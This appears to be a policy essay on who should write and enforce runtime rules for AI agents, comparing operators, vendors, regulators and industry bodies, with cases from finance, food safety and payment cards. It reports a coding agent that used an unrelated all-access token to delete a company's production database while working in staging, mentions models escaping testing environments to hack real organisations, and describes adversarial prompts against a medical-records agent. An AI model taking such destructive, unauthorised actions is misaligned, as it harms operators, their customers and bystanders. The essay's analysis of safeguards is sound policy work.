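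Both stages made many errors. Security engineers had written their own list of rules for comparison. The best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53.3% of these rules in the human-resources documents and 19.4% in the security documents, while Claude 3.5 found less than 5% in either. At the second stage, GPT-4o classified between 68% and 73% of the test messages correctly. These models are old and the tests were small, with 100 inputs and 100 outputs for each system, so the percentages are weak evidence of what current models would achieve. The missing rules point to a more lasting problem with human review. An engineer can correct a bad rule on the page, but may not notice a missing one without rereading the documents, which is the work the system was supposed to save.

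Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, had a model write rules as Cedar policies instead of a prompt, so that fixed logic makes the decision at runtime. Gemini 3 Pro drafts the policies from the agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and the written rules. Cedar's software then checks for syntax errors, contradictions and policies that have no effect, while another model compares the draft's meaning with the original text. The system sends any objections back to Gemini for another attempt.

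They tested it on a policy of 88 rules for an agent that handles medical records. Earlier researchers had used GPT-5.2 to draft the policy and had written guardrails by hand for 23 of the rules. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs of the agent through their Cedar policies. In 49 adversarial runs, where the prompt tried to manipulate the agent into breaking the policy, the agent's actions had passed the checks on the earlier researchers' server. Cedar blocked 42 of these runs. In the other seven, the agent had either refused on its own or only looked something up.

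The 42 blocked runs are less impressive given that, under the same conditions, Cedar also blocked 85 of the 86 ordinary runs in which the agent tried to change a record. The two policies that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before any change. The replay probably exaggerates the obstruction, because a live agent, unlike a recorded one, could have responded to the denial by asking for confirmation. But it gives no evidence that the policies distinguish attacks from ordinary work. Mondl and colleagues, who work for the vendor Sondera, measured how much of the written policy they covered but did not measure usefulness. They warn that developers switch protections off when policies are too narrow.

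Of the 29 policies that blocked at least one call, 15 came from automatic translation of the 88 written rules. The other 14 came from restrictions that the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 copy from the earlier server's code.

AWS's authoring tool for Dogwood shows more openly which rules are missing. It splits a document into single rules, then returns one list of the rules it translated and another of those it set aside. "Act in the customer's best financial interest" goes on the second list because it names no action to check. So does a ban on wire transfers at weekends and on bank holidays, because Dogwood has no calendar. The operator can then handle those rules some other way. AWS publishes no error rate for the translations. It warns that its checks cannot confirm that a policy means what its author intended, so the document's owner has to judge that.

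Careful wording can help a model apply rules as the operator intended. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested rules in plain English, which a model applies directly by estimating the probability that an action matches each one. With one-sentence definitions, the model Jev 1.14 caught 89.3% of the rule violations in a set of synthetic actions, but it also interrupted 30.6% of the harmless actions. Beno then added examples and counterexamples, so that a rule about permanent deletion, for instance, would exclude moving a file to the trash. With these additions, Jev caught 98.2% of the violations and interrupted 4.8% of the harmless actions. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the additions, so an operator need not draft them unaided. However, the correct answers in the test followed the fuller wording, so some of the earlier "errors" were reasonable readings of a vague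 rule. In a real company, only the operator can say which reading it meant. Beno ran the test for a product that his company sells.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database on April 24, 2026. PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car-rental firms. The fullest accounts come from the two companies involved. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* while the data was still missing. Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for Railway, which hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, after the company had recovered the data.

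The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found some mismatched credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume and searched for a way to do so. It found an access token for Railway in an unrelated file and sent a single deletion request from the command line. The volume held the production data, and according to Crane the deletion took nine seconds.

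Crane reported that the backups on the volume were deleted too, which left PocketOS with a three-month-old copy. According to Abdelwahab, however, the deletion only made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, and Railway restored all the data, as it also keeps disaster backups at another site. In the meantime, Crane spent a Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records and emails.

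PocketOS had told the agent in writing not to do this sort of thing. Crane says that both Cursor's system prompt and PocketOS's project rules contained safety instructions, but nothing enforced the one that the agent later quoted. It forbids destructive git commands, meaning commands to the software that tracks changes in code, unless the user asks for them, so it did not cover a request to a hosting company. The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It gave that explanation afterwards, when Crane asked for one, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted.

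The token gave access to everything in PocketOS's Railway account. Crane had created it to manage web domains and did not know that it could delete volumes. Crane says Railway offers no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab replies that customers can limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment, but concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious. These limits might not have helped, because they restrict where a token works, and Abdelwahab describes no token that can manage domains but not delete volumes. If the domains belonged to the production system, a token limited to that system could presumably still have deleted its database.

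All four kinds of author could have written a rule for this case, and the vendors here were two separate companies, Cursor and Railway.

| Author | Possible rule | Effect on the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Operator (PocketOS) | Keep Railway tokens away from the agent, or block its access to Railway | Prevents it |
| Vendor of the agent (Cursor) | Ask a person before any command that deletes remote data | Prevents it if the check recognises the command and the person refuses |
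| Vendor of the hosting (Railway) | Hold every deletion for 48 hours | Makes it reversible |
| Regulator | Require hosting companies to make deletions reversible | Makes it reversible if the host complies |
| Industry body | Make reversible deletion a condition of certification | Makes it reversible if the host is certified |

As the operator, PocketOS knew that no staging task required deleting production data, so it could have prevented the deletion outright. But it did not know that the token in the file made the deletion possible. Railway knew that, and also knew that requests sent directly to its servers deleted a volume at once, while deletions made through the dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. The operator's local knowledge therefore covered only part of the danger. A gateway like AWS's would not have helped, because the agent sent its request straight to Railway. Crane quotes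 Cursor's documentation on guardrails that can stop destructive commands, but does not say whether PocketOS had switched them on.

Railway wrote its rule within a week, announcing on May 1 that volume deletions sent directly to its servers would also wait 48 hours (Railway, 2026). The delay means Railway does not have to distinguish an agent's mistake from a routine script that uses the same token, which it cannot do. The shop could not protect its refunds this way, because a fraudster who receives $5,000 can move it within minutes. Somebody has to judge such a payment before it is sent, using the shop's knowledge of its orders and customers.

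## The case for rules required by regulators

The deletion at PocketOS also put the bookings of people who had only rented a car at risk. They had a contract with a rental firm but none with PocketOS, Cursor or Railway, so they had no say in what the agent could delete. The online shop's agent could also harm people who have never dealt with the shop, because the shop holds the home addresses of people to whom its customers send presents. If the agent gives one of those addresses to a violent former partner who poses as the sender, the victim cannot invoke the shop's terms of service because the victim never agreed to them.

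Larger cases came in the summer of 2026. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from testing environments and hacked real organisations. The models were being tested and not yet deployed by an operator, but the victims had no say in the safeguards.

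Strangers get too little protection because they don't pay for it. Suppose a check on an agent's outgoing email would cost a shop $5,000 a year, save it $2,000 in losses, and spare strangers $20,000 in harm. The check is worth far more than it costs, but the shop would lose $3,000 a year by installing it, and a rival without the check could charge less. A vendor has little reason to add a check that its customers don't want, and an industry body can bind only its members. A legislature can require the check of every shop, so that none can undercut the others by leaving it out. The people whose addresses the shop holds can also vote for that legislature.

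The argument for these rules applies only to businesses that regulators can fine. The EU's AI Act covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in the Union, but a criminal who runs an agent from a server abroad will ignore it.

### The rule, the result or the process

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts regulations by the stage of a firm's work they target. Technology-based regulation prescribes what a firm does, performance-based regulation the result, and management-based regulation how the firm plans and writes its own internal rules. A law on refund agents could take any of these forms.

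| What the law fixes | Coglianese and Lazer's term | A law for refund agents |
|---|---|---|
| The exact rule | Technology-based | A person must approve every refund above $100 |
| The result | Performance-based | At most one refund in 10,000 may go to someone who is not entitled to it |
| The process | Management-based | Each shop must work out how its agent could pay the wrong person, set limits, enforce them and keep records |

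A $100 threshold would hold up most refunds at a furniture shop and almost none at a shop that sells phone cases. The one-in-10,000 target suits both shops, but a regulator enforcing it would have to count wrongful refunds, and a successful fraud looks like an honest refund in the shop's records. Coglianese and Lazer find a strong case for management-based regulation when firms differ widely or change quickly and their results are expensive to measure. Both conditions hold for most agents. Shops, banks and hospitals use them for different work, and an agent may behave differently after its vendor replaces the model.

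The best form can still vary from rule to rule. A regulator could write out "Send a refund only to the card that paid" in full, because the rule suits nearly every shop and an inspector can check it against payment records.

Coglianese and Lazer's example from food safety shows how a regulator can require limits without choosing them. American meat inspectors used to rely on sight and smell, which do not reveal bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture made meat and poultry plants adopt a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). Each plant lists the hazards at every stage of production and identifies the points where it can control them, such as a cooking step. For each point it sets a limit, such as a minimum temperature, and decides how often to measure it and what to do when a batch misses it. The plant also keeps records. The department does not approve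 the plan in advance, but its inspectors can read the records, take samples, and cite a plant whose plan is inadequate or whose food is contaminated. At the shop, the payment tool would be a control point and the $100 refund threshold its limit.

A law of this type can also require too little. Massachusetts requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but it does not require them to carry out the plans, and it keeps the plans confidential. Under a similar law for agents, a shop could comply by setting a refund limit only in its agent's system prompt.

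Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, conclude that management-based strategies can help but are unlikely to produce results reliable enough to be the main form of environmental protection. This is a reason to combine such strategies with a few exact rules, such as the one about the card used for payment.

### The European Union's AI Act

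The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is mostly management-based. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems. Some of these duties fall on the provider, usually a vendor, which develops the system or sells it under its own name. Others fall on the deployer, the Act's term for an operator. The Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are broad enough to cover them, though the Commission calls its regulatory thinking on agents "only preliminary".

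An agent can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its intended purpose falls within a listed area. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the list includes employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, but not retail refunds.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) counts an agent as high-risk if its vendor presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, so a vendor can't avoid the category by being vague about what its agent is for. Excluding those uses in the terms of service does not help if the advertising promotes them. An operator can also take on a provider's duties by putting an agent to a high-risk use, as a shop would if it used its refund agent to screen job applicants. The guidelines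 are still a draft, and even the final version will not be binding.

Three articles of the Act come closest to runtime rules. In the European Commission's online edition, Article 12 covers logs, Article 14 covers human oversight, and Article 26 covers the duties of operators.

| Duty for high-risk systems | Who has it | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Build the system so that it can record events automatically | Provider | Which tool calls and verdicts to record |
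| Keep the logs for at least six months | Operator | How often to review them |
| Let a person override the system or stop it safely | Provider, partly through measures that the operator carries out | Which actions wait for approval |
| Assign competent people to oversee the system | Operator | How many people, and how closely they watch |
| Monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the authorities if it presents a risk | Operator | Which warning signs to look for, beyond the provider's instructions |

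None of these duties blocks a bad action by itself. Somebody has to press a "stop" button in time, and the agent at PocketOS took only nine seconds to act. Approval requests work only if people read them, and Claude Code users approve more than nine in ten. But Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's autonomy, so an authority could argue that an agent that acts within seconds needs an automatic block.

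The Act's preamble supports that reading. *Recital 73*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". An enforcement point outside the agent's reach would fit that description. But a recital only guides how the law is interpreted, and this one applies "where appropriate" and does not specify what the constraints should be.

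The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the listed areas, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already on the market by the relevant date stays exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. Vendors change their agents often, so how long an agent stays exempt will depend largely on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

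One part of the Act already covers the shop's agent. Since August 2, 2026, transparency rules have required that people dealing with an agent be able to tell that they are talking to an AI system.

### Guidance in Singapore and the US, and law in China

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a framework for AI agents in January 2026. It recommends that organisations limit the tools and data an agent can use and choose checkpoints where a person must approve an action, such as before the agent permanently deletes data or makes a payment. Letting each organisation choose its own checkpoints resembles management-based regulation, but the framework is voluntary.

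Since August 2023, China's interim measures on generative AI have applied to companies that offer such services to the public there. A provider that discovers a user doing something illegal with its service must warn the user, restrict or end access, keep records and report the matter. These duties can apply to an agent that the public uses through a chat window. But the measures mainly govern content and users' conduct, and they set no conditions for an agent's individual tool calls.

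US federal agencies now write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI", as an executive order of September 29, 2026 requires. The new name does not mean the systems are more capable.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for federal computer systems. In August 2025, NIST announced a series of "overlays" that adapt the catalogue to particular uses of AI, with one planned for single agents and another for systems of several agents (NIST, 2025). NIST renamed the series COSIS on October 20, 2026, according to the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. By then, 14 months after the announcement, NIST had posted an annotated outline for predictive AI, which makes forecasts and classifications, but had not posted an agent overlay.

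Guidance for the developers of the most capable agents arrived sooner. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, appeared that October and contains ten voluntary practices. It is mainly for organisations that train or test such agents, though it may also apply to operators. The agencies recommend limiting an agent's access to what its task requires and sending its network traffic through a monitored gateway. They also recommend that the organisation write its own "control policy", which sets out responses to defined scenarios, and have infrastructure to enforce it automatically.

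The agencies define an "SI control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the policies, controls or security measures "imposed by the operator". These policies can be explicit or implicit, and they define the agent's task or keep it under human oversight. The operator's rules therefore largely determine what counts as an incident. If the shop forbids refunds above $100, an unprompted $500 refund by its agent is an incident. Without a stated limit, somebody would have to argue that the refund broke an implicit one.

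This definition suits an organisation that wants to know whether it still controls its agent, but it leaves out some harms to outsiders. Such harm affects how severe a control incident is, but not whether an event counts as one. If the shop's rules allow the agent to disclose a gift recipient's address, the disclosure breaks no policy, however much harm it causes. The agencies also treat an action that results from planted text as instructed, so a fraudster who hijacks the agent this way does not cause a control incident. The hijacking may still be an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which is defined separately.

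### The Market Access Rule

American stockbrokers have worked under a binding version of this arrangement for more than a decade. Only brokers and other members may send orders directly to a stock exchange. Before 2010, some brokers let trading firms' computers send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's identity, bypassing the broker's checks. A faulty program could send thousands of orders before anyone at the broker noticed.

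The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010. The rule requires brokers to run automatic checks on each order before it reaches the exchange. The checks must reject orders that would exceed a credit or capital limit, orders with an implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates. The broker must keep these checks under its direct and exclusive control, even when the orders come from a customer's computer. It must also review the system every year, and its chief executive must certify that the system complies with the rule.

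The SEC rule specifies where limits are enforced and who controls that enforcement. It lets each broker set the limits themselves, because a sensible limit for a pension fund would be far too high for a small trading firm.

WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* quotes the SEC's aim for the rule, which is to protect other market participants and the stability of the financial system as well as the broker. That aim also matches the argument about strangers.

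### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In late July 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US stocks, installed new software on seven of the eight servers that routed its orders. A technician missed the eighth, which still held a trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new orders carried a signal that switched this function on. According to CLMR's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*, the router could then no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more.

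On August 1, while trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight sent four million unintended orders to the market in 45 minutes and traded more than 397 million shares, as City A.M.'s *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013) reports. Before trading began, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the incident, engineers removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which spread the fault to those servers.

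Knight lost $460 million even though it had set limits that should have stopped the orders. The account that accumulated the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but its positions reached several billion dollars. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that Knight had not linked its risk-monitoring tool to order entry, so exceeding a limit did not stop the orders.

In October 2013, in its first case under the rule, the SEC fined Knight $12 million and made it hire an independent consultant. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, according to Compliance Week. The SEC also criticised Knight for reviewing its controls mostly by listing them and confirming that they worked as intended, without considering what might happen if the order router malfunctioned. A shop could make the same mistake by testing that its gateway blocks a $101 refund without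 checking whether the agent has another way to reach the payment service.

The rule had been binding for about a year when Knight failed, and it did not prevent the loss. But it let the SEC punish Knight for not linking its limits to its orders, without having to show that any particular limit was wrong. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, and other brokers surely learned more from the loss. When an agent's mistake harms only strangers, its operator suffers no such loss, so the penalty has to provide most of the deterrent.

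A broker can also connect its limits properly but set them too high. In 2016 Merrill Lynch paid $12.5 million after the SEC found that it had set its controls "so high that it rendered them ineffective" (quoted in FindKnowDo's *SEC Settles Charges with Firm for Market Access Rule Violations*). Merrill's limit was five million shares per order for one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day. An operator could likewise make an agent's refund limit ineffective by setting it at $1 million.

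Both cases come from enforcement actions, which cover failures but not the runaway orders that brokers' checks stopped. They show two ways a firm can have limits and still lack protection, but not how common either is or how many accidents the rule has prevented.

### Whether regulators are too slow and know too little

Regulators have been slow with agents. *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (Duball, 2026) reports that the Commission's guidelines were due in February 2026 and appeared in draft on May 19. Adam Lin, by contrast, released two new attack patterns within about two hours of a request. A regulator also doesn't know that the shop's finance manager is away in August, or which refunds are routine there. This slowness and lack of local knowledge would be a decisive objection if an official had to write each attack pattern and refund limit.

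But a regulator can require a control without writing its details. A law could say that no agent may send a payment until a check outside the agent's control has compared it with a limit the operator set in advance. The law would not need to change when attackers reword their messages or when the shop starts selling more expensive kettles. The Market Access Rule and HACCP both work this way. The regulator needs to know that automated payments can go wrong quickly, which is much easier to learn than the right limit for each shop.

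The reply is less convincing when firms can't fill in the details themselves. The AI Act also leaves most details to others, including the bodies that write European harmonised standards, and those bodies' delay was one reason lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties. The SEC's rule did not have this problem because a broker could choose a capital limit without waiting for anyone. A duty to enforce a payment limit would be more like the SEC's rule than a duty to make an agent "robust", which a firm can hardly interpret without a standard.

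The regulator's lack of knowledge also matters when it inspects a firm, because it has to judge whether the firm's limits are reasonable. The SEC could compare Merrill's limit of five million shares with public trading figures. Nobody publishes such figures for refunds, so an inspector who suspected the shop's limit was too high would need the shop's own records. The AI Act's duty to keep logs would not help, because it covers only high-risk systems. The inspector would also need to know what limits similar shops use, and a new shop choosing its first limit would want the same information.

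## The case for standards written by industry bodies

An association of retailers could tell a new shop what refund limits similar shops set for their agents, and could give an inspector a figure to check the shop's limit against. A shop knows only its own losses and a vendor knows only those of its customers, but an association can collect this information from members who use agents from many vendors. If the members also control the standard's text, a vendor cannot loosen a rule on its own, the way Anthropic did when it began allowing pushes to a project's default branch.

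A shared standard also saves work. Suppose 50 vendors sell refund agents and 1,000 retailers each consider five of them. If every retailer does its own reviews, they will do 5,000. If all the retailers accept the same certificate, 50 audits are enough. Small shops gain the most, because they could not do a proper review themselves.

### One password rule, three bodies

Industries wrote their own security rules long before agents existed. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit, publishes the CIS Benchmarks, lists of recommended settings for products such as Windows. PCI DSS is the security standard for businesses that handle payment cards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes standards for the companies that run the electric grid. All three set a minimum password length.

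| | CIS Benchmark for Windows 11 | PCI DSS 4.0 | NERC's CIP-007-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum length | 14 characters | 12 characters, or 8 on systems that cannot handle 12 | 8 characters, or the most the device allows |
| Who decides the text | Volunteers and CIS staff, by consensus | The card brands, after members comment | The industry by ballot, then a federal regulator |
| Who pays for the body | Largely members who buy extra tools | Member firms and assessors, through fees | Electricity customers, through charges on utilities |
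| What gives the rule force | The operator's choice | A contract with a bank | Federal law |

A company that takes card payments, runs Windows and operates a power station could meet all three industry standards for password length by using 14-character passwords. But it would still have to complete separate paperwork for each standard, so industry standards reduce an operator's work only if there are few of them.

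CIS has the most open process. As CIS describes it, a team of volunteer experts chooses the scope and writes a draft. Other volunteers then test the draft and comment on it, and the team and a CIS employee revise it until they have dealt with all the comments. A final two-week review follows. More than 12,000 people take part across the benchmarks.

Each CIS recommendation comes with its purpose, its likely side effects, instructions for applying it, and a way to prove that it is in place. For the password-length rule, an auditor opens a named Windows menu and confirms that the minimum is set to 14 or more. CIS can be this exact because the menu is the same in every company. Even so, it tells organisations to adjust the number to their needs, and warns that users may leave written copies of very long passwords lying around.

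CIS Benchmarks are voluntary, but other rule-makers use them. The US Department of Defense accepts them as an alternative to its own configuration guides for cloud computing, and PCI DSS refers to them as a recognised standard. A voluntary rule can therefore become a condition of doing business without any change to its text.

Contracts make PCI DSS binding. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Founding Members*, five card brands, including Visa and Mastercard, founded the council in 2006 and share its ownership and governance equally. Each brand includes the standard in its own compliance programme. The council does not penalise anyone for breaking the standard. According to PrismPay's *Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council*, the brands enforce it along with the acquirers, the banks that process card payments for shops.

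To accept cards, the online shop needs a contract with an acquirer, and that contract requires it to follow PCI DSS. If the shop breaks the standard, a card brand can fine the acquirer, which can pass the fine on to the shop or stop processing its payments. Large merchants generally have an assessor check them every year, while most small ones fill in a self-assessment questionnaire. The shop pays for its own assessment and has no vote on the standard.

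NERC's standards have the force of law. They were mostly voluntary until a blackout in August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. In 2005 Congress provided for mandatory standards and put the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) in charge of approving them.

A NERC team drafts each standard, and the industry votes on it in segments, such as transmission owners, generators and large customers. NERC weights the votes so that a segment can't outvote the rest just by having more members, and a standard needs two-thirds of the weighted vote. After NERC's board adopts it, FERC can approve it or send it back. FERC can also order NERC to deal with a particular danger, but it cannot write the standard itself. Once a standard is in force, auditors from NERC's regional organisations inspect the utilities, and penalties can exceed $1 million per violation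 per day.

Under the Market Access Rule, the regulator wrote the duty and each broker chose its own limits, whereas engineers from the electricity industry write the duty and FERC makes it binding. The electricity arrangement could suit AI agents if regulators know too little to write technical requirements but want to bind companies that would never adopt them voluntarily.

### Ten risks without rules

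OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications is voluntary. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) published it after more than a year of work by over 100 contributors. Its review board included people from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. The contributors and their employers supply much of the working time the list requires.

Polygraf AI's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* lists ten risks: goal hijack, tool misuse, identity abuse, supply chain, code execution, memory poisoning, communication between agents, cascading failures, trust exploitation and rogue agents. OWASP adds mitigations, but not rules that a computer can run. A shop that reads about tool misuse learns that its refund tool needs a limit, but it still has to choose the amount, write the code that checks it and put that code where the agent cannot avoid it. An auditor can ask whether the shop has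 considered all ten risks, but cannot run the list as a test that the agent passes or fails.

OWASP has since taken over a project that could help with the missing step. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* defines how agent platforms expose hooks for safety rules, so that the same rule can run on different platforms. It is separate from Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, which has the same initials. 01net's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for Runtime Governance of AI Agents* quotes a promise from the OWASP standard's backers that no single company owns or controls it. If platforms adopt the standard, a retailers' association could write one rule to block duplicate refunds and give it to every member. The association would still have to write that rule, because the standard covers where rules attach, not which refunds to block.

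### AIUC-1 and the insurer behind it

AIUC-1 contains more that an auditor can test. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells insurance for agents, launched the standard in 2025. In July 2026 it sent the standard's current text to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. The accompanying letter, AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, uses an unauthorised refund as its example.

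An auditor would look for settings that restrict the agent to approved tools, a limit on the rate or value of transactions, and records of the agent's tool calls. A tester would then try to make the agent exceed its authority. Companies have to repeat this test at least every three months. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls* describes the expected proof as a report covering the risks tested, the method, the findings and the deadlines for repairs.

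AIUC-1 divides its controls into "shoulds", such as transaction caps, and "mays", such as human approval for sensitive actions and a hook that checks each tool call against a policy before the call runs. A shop could therefore earn the certificate without asking a person to approve any refunds. AIUC also leaves the size of the cap to the company that uses the agent, so the standard's wording would allow a limit of $1 million.

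The link to insurance is meant to give companies a reason to take part. AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that companies whose agents pass the audit could get better insurance terms, as drivers do for cars with airbags. An insurer that pays for accidents also has reason to find out which controls prevent them.

One of the main advantages of an industry standard is that no single company controls it. AIUC-1 lacks this advantage because AIUC owns the standard, runs the technical tests, accredits the auditors and issues the certificates. AIUC does take advice widely. KPMG, which has had one of its own agents certified, describes a consortium of more than 250 security leaders from large companies, and the Cloud Security Alliance lists technical contributors from Stanford, MIT, MITRE and Google Cloud, among others.

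AIUC also works closely with the companies it tests. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes the process from the viewpoint of Schellman, an auditing firm that AIUC has accredited. AIUC's staff first look for gaps in the applicant's controls and help to close them. They then test the agent, and the auditor examines the evidence. The process usually takes four to eight weeks.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser compares the certification to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. The applicant chooses its auditor and decides which agent to submit. AIUC's founders reply that lax certificates would cost AIUC money, since it insures certified agents. This gives AIUC a reason to be strict, but a weak one for any certified agent it does not insure.

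In October 2026, AIUC gained a more established partner when the AICPA joined it in offering a certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The AICPA is the American accountants' association that governs SOC 2, a widely used audit of how service companies protect data.

A certificate for a vendor's agent is also little evidence of how an operator has set it up. KPMG names Cursor among the companies with certified operations, and Cursor's agent deleted PocketOS's database. No audit of Cursor could have revealed that one of PocketOS's files held a token with access to everything. AIUC likewise warns that vendors' certificates do not prove that a particular deployment is properly configured. It recommends a new assessment when an agent's model, tools, credentials or spending authority changes. In the example of the 50 vendors and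 1,000 retailers, the 50 audits would therefore replace only part of the 5,000 reviews.

### Rules for agents that pay

Card networks can go further than OWASP or AIUC because every card payment passes through their systems. In 2025 Mastercard introduced Agent Pay and Visa introduced Intelligent Commerce, both for agents that buy things on a cardholder's behalf. The agent receives a token that replaces the card number and is tied to that agent and to limits the cardholder has agreed to. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, has the agent sign its messages cryptographically so a shop can tell it from an unknown bot.

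A payment network can decline a payment when the token or the amount is wrong, which puts enforcement outside the agent's control. An auditor can check the same details in the payment records. But the amount doesn't show whether the customer wanted a kettle or a toaster. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, addresses this by having the user sign a record of what the agent may buy.

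Visa and Mastercard were once associations of banks but are now listed companies, and each sets its own rules. Shops and banks pay for the networks through fees. The two companies therefore write rules much as vendors do, though few vendors have as much power over the businesses that use them.

The card networks' contracts also generally require merchants to send refunds to the card that paid, with some exceptions. A legislature that adopted this rule for agents would be copying one that many merchants already have to follow. The law would also cover other payment methods and impose a penalty that does not depend on a card network noticing the breach.

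### Governments that ask industry to write

The US government has asked industry to lead on standards for agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* launched a programme to support this on February 17, 2026. Its three parts are support for industry-led standards, support for open-source protocols, and research into agent security and identity. NIST asked for written comments, with deadlines in March and April, and planned meetings with particular sectors from April.

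Taxpayers fund NIST's share of this work, and companies pay for the engineers they send. The launch included no text to vote on, and the announcement contains no controls that an auditor could check. It also doesn't require companies to adopt any standards that emerge. FERC, by contrast, can order NERC to produce a standard and then make it binding.

The European Union gives industry standards a legal effect while leaving them voluntary. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a high-risk system that meets a harmonised standard benefits from a "presumption of conformity" with the legal requirements that the standard covers. The process has four steps:

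1. The European Commission asks the European standards organisations, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, for a standard on a particular requirement.
2. Experts, many of them sent and paid for by companies, write a draft in a joint committee.
3. National standards bodies collect comments and vote, with larger countries' votes counting for more.
4. The Commission assesses the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption begins then.

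Suppose a vendor sells an agent that screens job applicants. The Act treats this as a high-risk use and requires that a person be able to oversee the system. If a harmonised standard on human oversight listed the necessary controls and tests, the vendor could follow the list, and an authority that objected would have to show why the system still broke the law. The vendor could use another method, but would then have to prove that it met the requirement.

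The presumption mainly helps vendors, because it covers requirements for the system but not the operator's separate duties. It doesn't apply to the shop's refund agent, which is not high-risk.

The standards are late. The Commission originally wanted them by April 2025, but the first draft released for public comment, on quality management, came out in October 2025, and the full set was still not ready when lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties in 2026. The draft closest to runtime rules covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Until the Official Journal lists a standard, following its draft may be sensible preparation but creates no presumption of conformity. If the standards organisations fail to deliver, the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" instead.

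### Whether consensus is too slow and too vague

The older bodies are slow too, even after they have finished writing.

| Standard | Published or adopted | Binding | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS 4.0, first requirements | March 2022 | March 2024 | 24 months |
| PCI DSS 4.0, requirements with a later deadline | March 2022 | March 2025 | 36 months |
| NERC's CIP-013-1, on the security of suppliers | August 2017 | October 2020 | 38 months |

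NERC's total was even longer, because FERC had ordered the supplier standard in July 2016, 51 months before utilities had to comply. The pandemic accounts for only three of those months. By comparison, Anthropic's list of blocked actions for Claude Code roughly doubled in the nine months after its launch.

Industry bodies can reply that much of this time is meant to let companies prepare to comply. PCI DSS used to require seven characters in a password, and its new rule requiring 12 was among those with the later deadline. Some firms had to replace old payment software first, but any firm that could comply in 2022 was free to do so. Companies should need much less time to comply with rules for agents, since a new refund limit takes two or three minutes to deploy on AWS's gateway. A standard for agents could reasonably give companies three months to comply, instead of the three years PCI DSS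 allowed.

That reply does not cover the time spent on drafting. OWASP took more than a year to agree on ten risks, and the European committees have missed their deadline by well over a year. AIUC has been faster, publishing one revision in the first quarter of 2026 and another in July, but it does not need to win a ballot before publishing a change. Some of the delay comes from letting many firms decide. Consensus is therefore a poor way to describe attack patterns, which may be out of date within weeks, but the delay matters less for durable rules, such as a mandatory check on every payment.

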